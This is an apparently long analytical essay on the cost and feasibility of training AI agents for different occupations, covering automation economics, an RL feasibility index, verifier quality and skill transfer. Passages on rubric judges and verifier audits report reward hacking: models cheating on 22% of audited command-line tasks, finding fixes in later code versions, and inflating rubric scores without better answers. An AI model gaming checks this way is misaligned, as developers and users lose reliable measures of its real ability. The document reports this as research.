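Computer vision is an earlier example of a technology that could do the work but often cost too much. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines which visual tasks US businesses could automate with it for less than they pay workers to do them. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000. They spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a camera system that did this would save about $14,000 a year. In the study's main scenario, a system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, so maintenance alone would cost about 17 times what the bakery would save.

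From O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, the team picked 414 tasks that depend on sight and are done in non-farm businesses. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate an automated system would have to be and what extra training data would cost. They used the answers to estimate how much data and computing power each system would need. Finally, for each firm, they compared the cost of building the system and running it for five years with the cost of the workers it would replace.

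Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in these businesses, and automation was worthwhile for only 23% of that amount. Even assuming free data, free computing power and a small $165,000 engineering project, the share rose only to 49%, because so much of the work is scattered across small firms. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

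Sharing systems between firms made a much bigger difference. If one system could do a given task for the entire US economy, it would be worthwhile to automate tasks that account for 88% of the pay for visual work. Sharing within an industry achieved most of this gain. In the bakery example, a little over 40 such bakeries could together cover the engineering cost.

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would share systems quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images. Firms may refuse to release the data an outside vendor needs, and the vendor has to win customers one at a time. In the team's simulation, automation spread widely within a decade if shared services grew by 20% a year, but took several decades if they grew by 5%.

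The 23% estimate relies on some rough inputs. The team applied the $1,765,000 figure to all 414 tasks, although it came from a single case study of a project that predicted time series and did not involve vision. But the result was not very sensitive to this figure. When the team assumed engineering costs were a fifth as high, the share rose to no more than 33%.

Two years later, several of the same researchers modeled firms that choose how accurate a system to buy, so that they can automate part of a task and keep workers for the rest (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). To estimate what accuracy costs, the researchers trained small image classifiers under 80 combinations of model size, data and number of categories, repeating each combination 50 times. If every firm built its own systems, automation was worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for visual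 tasks, mostly through partial automation. The figure rose to 96.7% if all firms in an industry group shared a system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy did. The 10.8% comes from a different cost model than the earlier 23%, so it doesn't show that automation had become less attractive.

In these experiments, later gains in accuracy cost much more than early ones. For a simple choice between two categories, a small system could replace 80% of the human labour. One with 4 times the data, 5 times the training steps and 20 times the parameters could replace 91%. This suggests that the payback formula overstates the savings from transfer, because it multiplies *F* by 1 − *t*, as if every part of a skill cost the same. If other training covers the easy 90% of a skill, the remaining 10% may cost far more than a tenth of *F*.

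Agents have an advantage over these camera systems because their developer can sell the same model to every employer from the outset, whereas the bakery in the 23% scenario has to pay for its own system. The results for shared systems are therefore the better guide for tasks that many employers have in common. Agents may also be easier to share, because language skills carry over between settings much better than visual ones, as Svanberg and colleagues observed.

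Local knowledge remains a problem for both technologies. One manufacturer in the team's case studies wanted a system to recognise its spare parts in photographs sent by customers. The team thought it unlikely that the developer of a general model would ever have the data to label one firm's parts, let alone every firm's. An agent that handles the manufacturer's orders would need the same information. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the team, describes two phases of automation. In the first, disruptive phase, firms automate tasks where doing so is already profitable. The second phase is slower and depends on new business models or much lower costs.

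### The cost of covering every job

A rich enough developer might consider buying training material for the whole economy. O\*NET lists 18,797 job tasks, of which 17,951 have a valid importance rating, according to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026). At $2,000 per training task, buying 100 for each of the 17,951 job tasks would cost about $3.6 billion, and buying 1,000 for each would cost about $36 billion. The $25 million budget for one occupation falls between these two levels of coverage. It includes 5,000 training tasks, and O\*NET lists about 20 job tasks per occupation, which works out to about 250 training tasks for each job task.

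The totals exclude environments, and adding computing power at Mechanize's price would more than double them. But they also include a lot of work that agents can't practise in software. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used a language model to classify the tasks in the same catalogue, and it judged that 43.9% require a physical body. Without these, the training tasks would cost about $2 billion or $20 billion. Other job tasks overlap, which would reduce the cost further. For example, legal secretaries and chief executives both draft letters, though the executives' letters are harder to write and to score.

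The $36 billion total is affordable, at a third of one percent of the roughly $10.8 trillion that US employees earn each year. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says companies that supply expert data and environments have revenue of billions of dollars a year, and he expects it to reach tens of billions soon. But a developer can still choose to buy material only for the occupations where it pays for itself in days, and leave out others, such as geographers.

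A developer might include the geographers anyway if training on their tasks made the model better at other work. Amodei gives this kind of generalisation as Anthropic's reason for building environments. The payback formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the wages in one occupation. A developer who wants generalisation could therefore find a varied collection of tasks worth buying even if some of the occupations in it never paid for themselves.

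The other limit is time. If an expert needs 10 hours to create a task, the smaller programme takes 18 million hours, or about 9,000 people working full-time for a year. The larger one takes 90,000 people, and other experts have to check the tasks. The section on takeoff forecasts covers how quickly the industry could do this, but the work would be divided very unevenly between occupations. Creating 5,000 tasks takes 50,000 hours, which is about three minutes per person if shared among all the human resources specialists in the country, and 36 hours per person if shared among all the geographers. If a skill needs 200 experts, the low end of Patel's "hundreds", a developer would have to recruit one in seven American geographers.

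For large occupations, time is a tighter limit than money. A developer recoups its spending so quickly that it has good reason to pay extra for anything that speeds up the work, but it still has to wait while experts write the tasks and others check them. For small occupations, money is usually the tighter limit, and a developer willing to take the loss would still have to find enough experts in a profession that has few of them.

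## Which occupations can be simulated and checked

The budgets for human resources specialists and historians apply only if a developer can turn their work into training tasks. This requires a way to check the result, a copy of the setting, and the ability to restart the same attempt thousands of times. Karpathy's conditions (resettable, efficient and rewardable) cover checking and repeating. Copying the setting is a separate requirement, because work can have a clear result and still take place somewhere a developer can't reproduce.

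### Four kinds of work

| Work | Checking the result | Copying the setting | Repeating the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Automatic tests | Cheap and exact | Unlimited |
| Buying something online | The shop's order record | Possible, at a price | Only in a copy of the shop |
| Negotiating a merger | Terms at once, value after years | No faithful copy of the other side | Only against a stand-in |
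| Psychotherapy | Slow, and experts disagree | No faithful copy of the patient | Only with a stand-in |

SWE-bench is a widely used set of real bugs from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each bug has two groups of automatic tests. One group fails on the faulty code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes from the start and has to keep passing, so a fix that breaks something else gets no credit. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, but not the tests. A developer can put the whole project in a container (a sealed package of files and programs), start a thousand identical copies and delete them all afterwards.

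An online purchase is also easy to check, because the shop records the item, the price and the address. But every attempt in a real shop costs money and sends out a parcel, and the owner may not want AI agents on the site. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. A developer can instead buy a copy of the site or work with a willing company. OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping, and Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create environments or tasks.

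A merger negotiation is much slower to check. A developer could have a second language model play the other company and restart the talks as often as it liked. But the agent would learn what persuades a language model, which has no shareholders to answer to and no rival bid to conceal.

A language model could also play a psychotherapy patient. Checking the agent's work is even harder in this case, because therapists disagree about what a good session looks like, and a real patient's recovery takes months and has many causes.

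In every case except the bug fix, repeating the task depends on a simulation of the real setting or person. More money buys a better simulation of a shop, but it is much less clear that it buys a faithful simulation of a chief executive or a patient.

### Why computer use lagged behind coding

In the June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that work has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a developer can run many rollouts in parallel in a replayable simulator that responds the same way each time.

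Patel uses this idea to explain why computer use, in which an agent operates websites and programs as a person would, had progressed much more slowly than coding when he wrote, even though its results are easy to verify. He also notes that models see far less good visual material in pretraining, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, which quickly fills a model's context window. But he thinks people underrate grindability. A thousand agents can each practise on an identical copy of a code repository, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that all tried the same checkout. Developers therefore have to build copies of the applications, which still took a lot of human labour at the time.

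Models need so many attempts because they learn very little from each one. Patel says models in training need a million times as much data as a person to become competent at something new. He doesn't derive that number, but the gap is clearly large. Chi and colleagues' small model made about 61,000 attempts to gain four percentage points on spreadsheet tasks, whereas a person who has bought a few things on one shopping site can usually use another.

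Patel doesn't test his explanation against the others. One test would be to check whether computer use improves fastest in applications that have good copies, since a shortage of visual data should hold back all applications alike.

Before each new attempt, a useful copy also has to remove the emails that the last attempt sent and restore the records it changed. It must also keep the data of parallel attempts apart. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese feature on data companies, heavy parallel use could crash environments in 2025, though teams had such problems much less often in 2026. Many vendors still deliver static material in which a person has already taken every step, so the environment may be unable to show what happens if the model tries a different route.

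Some vendors buy the internal records of bankrupt companies to make their simulated offices more realistic. One of them, Humanlaya, looks for firms that had about 100 employees at their peak. Old emails show what an employee did but seldom fully explain why, so the vendor still has to find people who can.

Patel doubts that developers can build practice environments for some kinds of work, such as starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can run the same election a thousand times with one speech changed to find out whether the speech mattered. He also mentions trading, where a developer can replay old market prices, but those prices don't react to the agent's orders. Agents could still become good at such work if skills carry over from tasks they can practise.

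### An index of 894 occupations

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to measure how much work suits this kind of training. Their RL Feasibility Index covers 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O\*NET. They developed a scoring guide with RL experts and had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, use it to score each task. The model was also given the name of the occupation, because the same task can involve different work in different jobs. To "prepare reports", a statistical assistant formats tables, while a chief sustainability officer weighs qualitative evidence and other people's views.

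The language model first decides whether a task requires a physical body. If so, the task scores zero, because RL environments exist in software. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have given the share of such tasks as both 43.9% and 40.7%, and the lower figure matches their count of 10,640 tasks that passed. Each of these gets a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

- how objectively someone can verify the result
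- how cheaply and faithfully software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information exists in digital form
- how similar one instance of the task is to the next
- how few decisions the worker has to make in sequence
- how often feedback arrives, and how specific it is
- how easily an agent can work through programming interfaces instead of a screen
- whether the work leaves a product that someone can inspect

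All eight count equally. If *D̄* is their average, then

index = 100 × (*D̄* − 1) / 9

A task that scores 5 on everything gets about 44. An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, weighted by O\*NET's rating of each task's importance.

The tasks that passed score 45.5 on average. Occupations average 26.9, and none exceeds 71, because most mix digital tasks with physical ones. Digital tasks score highest on whether they leave a product to inspect (6.4 on average) and lower on whether the result can be verified (4.5). Office work usually produces something like a document or a table, but there is often no objective way to judge its quality.

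Power plant operators, railroad conductors and aircraft cargo supervisors score high on the index. Their work has clear outcomes, a limited set of possible actions and instruments that give immediate readings. Chief executives, physicians, musicians and microbiologists score low, and occupations made up of physical tasks score close to zero. The index is highest for mid-career workers with upper-middle wages and lower at both ends of the pay scale.

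Earlier measures assess whether AI can already help with a task. The best-known one, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, rates whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. That measure and the newer one have a correlation of 0.88 across occupations, mainly because physical work scores low on both. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.15. For example, a language model can help a chief executive draft a speech even if no developer can build an environment for running a company.

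They also looked for an effect on hiring by comparing job openings in 867 occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The data covered 51 months, and the comparison allowed for trends shared by each broad group of occupations. After the release, an occupation one standard deviation higher on the index (about 15 points) had 2.9% fewer openings than otherwise expected. The *p*-value is 0.085, so if the index had no relation to hiring, a difference at least this large would appear in about one in 12 studies.

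That is weak evidence, and the starting date makes it weaker. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1 model, which came out in September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT. Any decline in openings before then probably had a cause other than this wave of RL.

One problem with the scores is that the language model gave all eight for a task at once. They are so closely correlated that a single factor accounts for 65% of their variation. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink interpret this as a sign that the dimensions reflect one underlying property, but it could also mean that the model's general impression of each task influenced every score. They checked the guide against confirmed cases of deployment, but left a comparison with human experts for later work.

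Averaging also hides obstacles that would stop training altogether. A task that scores 10 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification gets an index of 87.5, almost twice the average for digital tasks, even though nobody could reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one.

The index also doesn't estimate cost. Under the guide, scores depend on what will be feasible within five years, including how cheaply software can simulate the setting, but not on what the experts would charge or what the trained agent would earn. Some high-scoring occupations pay poorly, which weakens the case for investing in them.

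### Training on work with no single right answer

When a judging model applies a rubric, an answer's score is the share of the available points it earns. Suppose a rubric for a legal question gives 5 points for naming the right statute, 3 for explaining the deadline and 2 for not inventing a precedent. An answer that names the right statute and contains no invented precedent, but doesn't explain the deadline, scores 0.7. Partial credit makes a group of rollouts less likely to tie.

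In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tried this in law. They had a language model turn court opinions and other public legal documents into 2,800 questions, each with a rubric of about 17 criteria. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these questions and tested it on PRBench-Legal, a set of 500 prompts with rubrics from experts. Its score rose from 0.280 to 0.441, while a model about 100 times as large scored 0.404 without the legal training.

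Much of the gain depended on writing questions of the right difficulty. When the question writer worked from a simple prompt, the questions were often so hard that most or all of the small model's attempts scored zero, which left little or no difference in scores for GRPO to use. Training on the same number of these questions raised the score only to 0.377.

Answering written questions is a small part of a lawyer's work, and a score of 0.441 is less than half the points. Still, Kulikov and colleagues improved a model's legal reasoning without paying a lawyer to write each rubric. Whether developers can generally do without experts is less clear. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a paper on training models to answer medical questions, cites a benchmark that found a persistent gap between rubrics written by experts and those written by models. Huxiu reports that vendors in China break some tasks into 40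 or 50 criteria, occasionally more than 100, and charge more for those tasks.

Partial credit can also make an agent look more useful than it is. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that the strongest public model met every criterion on only 30.8% of tasks in CoreCraft, a test that grades agents with expert rubrics. An employer may care more about that number than about the average share of points earned.

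Training with a cheap judge can keep raising a model's score after its answers stop improving. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of a small model on medical questions with the same rubrics but different judging models. A panel of three stronger models checked the judges' decisions. With GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that this judge had newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

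The better judge could not make up for faults in the rubrics. When the panel used the rubric to compare answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the reason is how the rubrics awarded points. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it might go wrong.

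This casts some doubt on the legal result, since Kulikov and colleagues measured their gain only with rubrics. But they tested with different rubrics from those they used in training, which should have removed at least part of the effect. The medical experiment is also limited, because the trained model was small and no doctor judged whether its answers had become worse.

### The labour behind a reliable verifier

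Even bug fixes are harder to check than they look. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees explained that if the builder is careless, a model can search the web for the solution or open a later version of the project that already contains the fix. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited 1,860 tasks, drawn from five sets, in which agents work through a computer's command line. Three leading models, prompted to cheat but unable to see the verifier's code, succeeded in cheating on 409 tasks (22%). Some tasks had several weaknesses, so fixing one could leave others open.

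Finding such faults can be cheap. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that its checks on SWE-bench cost $14.36 in model fees. Repairing a verifier is harder, because the verifier can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct work.

OpenAI discovered how common this was in a set it had already paid experts to clean. In 2024, it had each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems reviewed by three software engineers and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. That took 5,097 reviews, or about ten per problem kept. The industry then used the set as a standard measure of coding ability.

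By early 2026, progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. Another team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). OpenAI had picked these problems because they were difficult, so the rate for the full benchmark is probably lower, but it is at least 16%.

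In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, the model had to fix one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other faults.

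Such tests harm training. Suppose 16 of 64 rollouts fix the bug, but the tests accept only the 4 that happen to use the expected name. Under GRPO, those 4 get an advantage of about +3.87, and the other 60 get −0.26, including the 12 correct ones. The update makes the steps in those 12 less likely, as it does for the real failures. Stricter tests prevent more cheating but risk rejecting more correct work.

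OpenAI's audit alone took at least 828 reviews, or at least six per problem. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the audit cost at least $600 per problem, which is within the usual price range for an entire new task.

The problems in SWE-bench Verified also came from public code that AI developers use for training, so all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce original fixes or details of problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *Auditing Reward Hackability* later sampled 100 tasks from version 2 of SWE-bench Pro and found that 23 were open to cheating.

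OpenAI now sees a growing need for tests like GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. It says this takes a lot of resources. Human grading would cost far more in training. The budget for one office occupation included 640,000 rollouts. If a person spent ten minutes grading each one at $100 an hour, grading would cost about $10.7 million, more than the high estimate for all other costs combined.

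## Whether skills carry over to work that was not trained

Training a model on one kind of work sometimes improves it at work it was not trained on. The extent of this transfer largely determines whether small occupations such as geography are worth training for, and whether agents can become good at work that developers can't simulate faithfully, such as merger negotiations.

### Three kinds of transfer

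A model trained on simple bookkeeping tasks in Excel, for example, may also get better at harder bookkeeping in Excel (transfer to harder tasks), at bookkeeping in a program it has never used (transfer to a new environment), or at a lawyer's work (transfer to a new occupation).

Transfer from easy tasks to harder ones is consistent with both P1 (reliable work requires practice on similar tasks) and P2 (each occupation needs its own material), because easy and hard bookkeeping are similar tasks in the same occupation. It mainly saves money, since experts can write fewer of the tasks that take them longest. Transfer to a new environment weakens P2 somewhat, because the developer needs fewer software replicas, though it may still need tasks from every occupation.

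Both premises deny that practising some occupations can make an agent reliable in a new one. If a model that had practised only bookkeeping and law could reliably plan deliveries, P1 would be false. P2 would be false too, because the developer would have nothing left to build for logistics. If the model only got somewhat better at planning deliveries, P1 could still be true, but the developer would need fewer logistics tasks.

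Occupations that use the same software, as lawyers and accountants largely do, still require different knowledge and have different standards for good work. An agent that handles unfamiliar software well may therefore still do legal work poorly.

Whether skills carry over to a new environment also depends on what counts as new. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by which actions the agent can take, how the environment changes in response, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting point and a test of success. Two environments count as one if an agent could never tell them apart by acting in them, even if their code differs. By this standard, a hundred copies of an online shop with different stock but the same buttons are closer to a hundred tasks than to a hundred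 environments.

### Training in one environment at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested transfer to harder tasks and to new environments. They used two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and five environments:

- WebShop, where the agent looks for a product that fits a description
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine
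- TextCraft, a game about crafting items, based on Minecraft
- ALFWorld, a simulated household with chores to do
- BabyAI, a simple grid world in which the agent follows instructions

The team trained the models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task. To measure transfer to harder tasks, the team split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the 7B model did on them before training. In WebShop, training on only the easy tasks raised the 7B model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks raised it to 81.4, so the easy tasks produced 94% of the gain that the hard tasks did. In SearchQA, the score on hard questions rose from 10.4 to 21.1 with easy training questions and to 27.0 with hard ones, so the easy questions produced about two thirds of the gain.

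Transfer may be weaker when the harder tasks are also much longer. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reports that training on a mix of short tasks helped only a little with unseen long tasks. Developers may therefore still have to pay for training data and environments for long tasks, even if they can save on those for shorter, difficult ones.

Transfer to new environments was much weaker. After training in WebShop, the 3B model scored 72.6 points higher there but only 6.3 points higher on average in the other four environments. Averaged across all five choices of training environment, the 3B model gained 50.7 points in its training environment and 3.3 points in the others. The 7B model gained 41.5 and 3.4 points, respectively.

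These averages hide large differences between environments. The table gives the 7B model's scores. The last column is the average score of four copies of the model, each trained in a different one of the other environments.

| Tested in | No training | Trained in the same environment | Trained in another environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | 32.5 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 | 31.1 |
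| TextCraft | 33.6 | 80.9 | 37.8 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | 25.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Here, *t* in the payback formula (the share of a skill that an agent gains from other training) is roughly the gain from training elsewhere divided by the gain from training in the environment itself. It is about 0.49 for BabyAI, less than 0.1 for WebShop and TextCraft, and zero or slightly negative for SearchQA and ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft benefit more easily because they require little background knowledge. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens," which gives the agent very little to learn from.

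After training in SearchQA, the 7B model scored 18.5 points higher in WebShop, which is more than the 14.9 points it gained in SearchQA itself. It had learned to search for the important details of a shopping request, whereas the untrained model tended to paste the whole request into the search bar.

Practice in BabyAI, by contrast, lowered the 7B model's average score in the four other environments by 3.2 points. Its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, while its scores in the other three rose by 1.8 points on average. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

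The team also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second. It generally did as well in the second as a model trained only there, and its performance in the first dropped little. For example, after training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for a model trained only in TextCraft, while its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing their tasks from the start.

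So a developer can add new kinds of work without starting again. But the developer still has to build just as much training material, because the model ended up doing well only in environments it had been trained in. Training in a second environment also didn't always improve scores in the remaining three. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

These percentages are a poor guide to the agents that companies now sell. The models were tiny and started from low scores, and the environments were closer to games than to jobs. In each test of transfer, the model had also practised in only one or two environments, which may be far too few for it to learn to handle an unfamiliar one.

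### The argument for training across many environments

In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues predicted that training across thousands of varied environments would overcome poor transfer, basing their prediction on the history of GPT-3. Before GPT-3, the best results in language processing came from fine-tuning a general model separately for each task. GPT-3 was trained on a very large and varied body of text, and it could often beat the fine-tuned models after seeing just a few examples of a task.

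Barnett and colleagues based their estimate of 10,000 years of human task-time on computing budgets. DeepSeek-R1's RL used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations on problems that would have taken a person about six years. They assume that RL will grow to about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, comparable to what leading developers spend on pretraining. If the number of attempts per task stays the same, the model needs

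6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ / 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years

of tasks. They consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude, since nobody knows how many attempts per task future training will use.

This calculation shows how much practice material a developer could use with a pretraining-sized budget. It doesn't show that an agent with that much practice could do work it has never practised. Barnett and colleagues base that claim on the analogy with GPT-3.

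These are also years of work around the clock, so the amount of material is larger than it sounds. Six years corresponds to 600,000 problems at five minutes each, or 50,000 hours. At the same rate, 10,000 years is about 88 million hours, or 44,000 years of ordinary full-time work. If each task would take a person eight hours, a developer would need about 11 million tasks, which would cost $2.2 billion to $22 billion at the usual $200 to $2,000 each.

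Barnett and colleagues propose avoiding much of this expense with "replication training", in which the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. The verifier compares the two programs. Because there is so much software to copy, developers would not need an expert to invent each task, although engineers would still have to write thorough tests.

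However, all of this practice is in software development. Barnett and colleagues doubt that it would make agents competent at high-level management or at planning outside narrow software domains, and they describe replication training as a bridge to some later method. So their cheapest source of variety doesn't cover most occupations, and agents in law or logistics would still depend on skills carrying over from programming.

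Zhang and colleagues argue that training on more tasks in the same environment makes an agent better under that environment's rules, but that the agent may fail when the rules change. An agent that practises under many different rules has to learn to work out new ones by trying things and observing the results. The BabyAI result fits this argument, because a model that has always received a list of actions does not need to learn to find them. It would have to if only some of its training environments provided the list.

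### What happens when developers add environments

*RLVE* (2025) directly tested the benefit of variety. The researchers trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each of which generates reasoning problems and checks the answers. To measure transfer, they then tested the models in 50 environments that were not used in training. All four models did better in these environments when they had trained on more environments. A shortage of data can't explain this, because even a single environment could generate an unlimited number of problems.

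The benefit also appears in agents that use software tools, though each added environment tends to help less. As *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments, and a single test of web search accounted for about half of the total improvement. *EnvFactory* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models with at most 8 billion parameters, which gained more when the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85.

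A few hundred varied environments can therefore help a lot, but an average of 38.5% is still far too low for reliable work. If gains keep shrinking, a developer may have to go back to building training material for each kind of work it wants to sell. These results don't show whether this will happen, because a stronger model might benefit more from the same environments.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a more informative comparison because its model was large and close to the best of its time. DeepSeek had an AI agent build 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. For each type of task, the agent collected data from the internet, wrote tools for using the data, and wrote a task with a solution and a verifier. The agent gradually made the tasks harder, and DeepSeek kept those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

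In one task, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without visiting the same city, hotel, attraction or restaurant twice. A more expensive hotel on the second day leaves less money for meals and tickets. Finding a plan that satisfies all of these conditions is hard, but checking whether a plan satisfies them is easy.

DeepSeek then took a version of V3.2 that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RL, and trained it only on these artificial tasks. Its scores rose on tool-use tests whose environments were not part of the training. DeepSeek compared it with V3.2-Exp, whose RL had covered only coding and search and had not improved scores on the same tests.

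This is good evidence that the kind of practice matters, and that a large model can transfer what it learns to unfamiliar tools. It doesn't show how the benefit depends on the number of environments, because DeepSeek changed the type of task instead. The tests also resembled the training in that both required the agent to choose the right tools and combine their results, so transferring skills to a different occupation would be a bigger step.

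Xiaomi got a different result when it trained a model on coding. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model trained on coding tasks in about 120,000 environments. Its scores rose on coding tests, and also on mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks. Xiaomi concludes that such training develops problem-solving skills that transfer broadly. The two companies started from different models and used different tests, so it's hard to say why training on coding helped in one case but not the other.

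Xiaomi's 120,000 environments were also less varied than one might expect from their number. They came from real software projects, but in all of them the agent had the same three tools, for running commands, editing text and finishing. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, Xiaomi had mostly added tasks. If so, its result suggests that enough practice in one kind of environment can sometimes transfer widely.

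Developers also have a more practical reason to train on many kinds of work at once, since training on only one can make a model worse at others. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model in 21 environments, including mathematics, coding, safety and chat. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training in all of them together gave stable gains, while training in only one led to severe losses on other tests. Something similar happened to the much smaller model in BabyAI.

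Narrow training doesn't always cause such damage. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a 124-billion-parameter model from Ant Group to write interactive web applications. They report that the model improved on some of the other tasks they tested and got worse on none.

### From one occupation to another

These experiments mostly measured transfer to new tools and puzzles, but P1 and P2 are about occupations. Companies that sell training material have published some results on more realistic office work.

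In Mercor's experiment, training on about 2,000 expert tasks raised a Qwen model's success rate from 16% to 27%. The training tasks came from management consulting, investment banking and corporate law, according to *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (Mercor, 2026). The test used different simulated companies and assignments but the same three professions. The gain therefore shows that a model can learn an occupation from practice and apply what it learned at a new company, which is consistent with both premises.

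Mercor also tested two models with a different harness, the software through which a model takes actions, and both kept most of their improvement. They also did better on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but not on two tests of difficult academic questions.

Skills transferred more in the smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, than in the larger one, with 397 billion. Mercor attributes this to the smaller model having learned to do more of its work by writing and running code, which is useful in almost any harness. The smaller model was also a newer version that had probably already had more training as an agent.

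Surge AI, another vendor, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on a collection of office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, search and files, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RL. The model's success rate rose by 17.3 percentage points on unseen tasks from the same collection. It also rose on three public tests, by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, 5.3 points on τ²-Bench and 3.5 points on BFCL-V4.

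The largest gain outside the collection was on Toolathlon. Surge's collection is called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", so its tasks presumably resemble Toolathlon's, though it included none of them. The other two gains are better evidence of transfer, and they are a fifth to a third as large as the gain on the collection itself. These fractions are not estimates of *t*, because Surge doesn't say how much the model would have gained from training on tasks like those in the public tests.

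Surge also compared rollouts from before and after RL. In one task, the model had to compare four library reports with a catalogue and write a list of books to add or delete. Before RL, it gathered the right evidence but never wrote the list; afterwards, it wrote the list and checked it. Finishing tasks would help in most office occupations, as would writing better search queries, which Xi and colleagues' small model learned to do in SearchQA. Working habits like these probably transfer more easily than the specialised knowledge of a tax accountant or a geographer, but none of these experiments measured the two separately.

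Two research teams have trained models on a much larger range of occupations. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 112,686 tasks from 612 occupations and trained models to imitate a stronger model's work on them. Their 35-billion-parameter model rose from 879 to 1565 Elo on GDPval-AA, a test based on OpenAI's GDPval. Under the standard formula for Elo, a rating system from chess, a 686-point difference means the higher-rated model wins about 98% of comparisons.

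*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 tasks from 65 occupations. The same base model's score rose from 1053 to 1352 on their version of the test, which corresponds to winning about 85% of comparisons with the original model. This doesn't show that the larger number of occupations made the difference, because the teams used different versions of the test and trained the base model to imitate different teacher models, and Zeng and colleagues found that a stronger teacher alone could add 235 points.

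Neither result is much evidence of whether skills transfer to a new occupation. A model trained on 612 occupations has probably been trained on most of the 44 in GDPval. These averages would be high whether training on each occupation helped with all the others or only with that occupation.

### Uneven skills in finished models

Another approach is to look at models already on the market. If skills transfer widely, a model that is excellent at mathematics and programming should not be bad at simple tasks.

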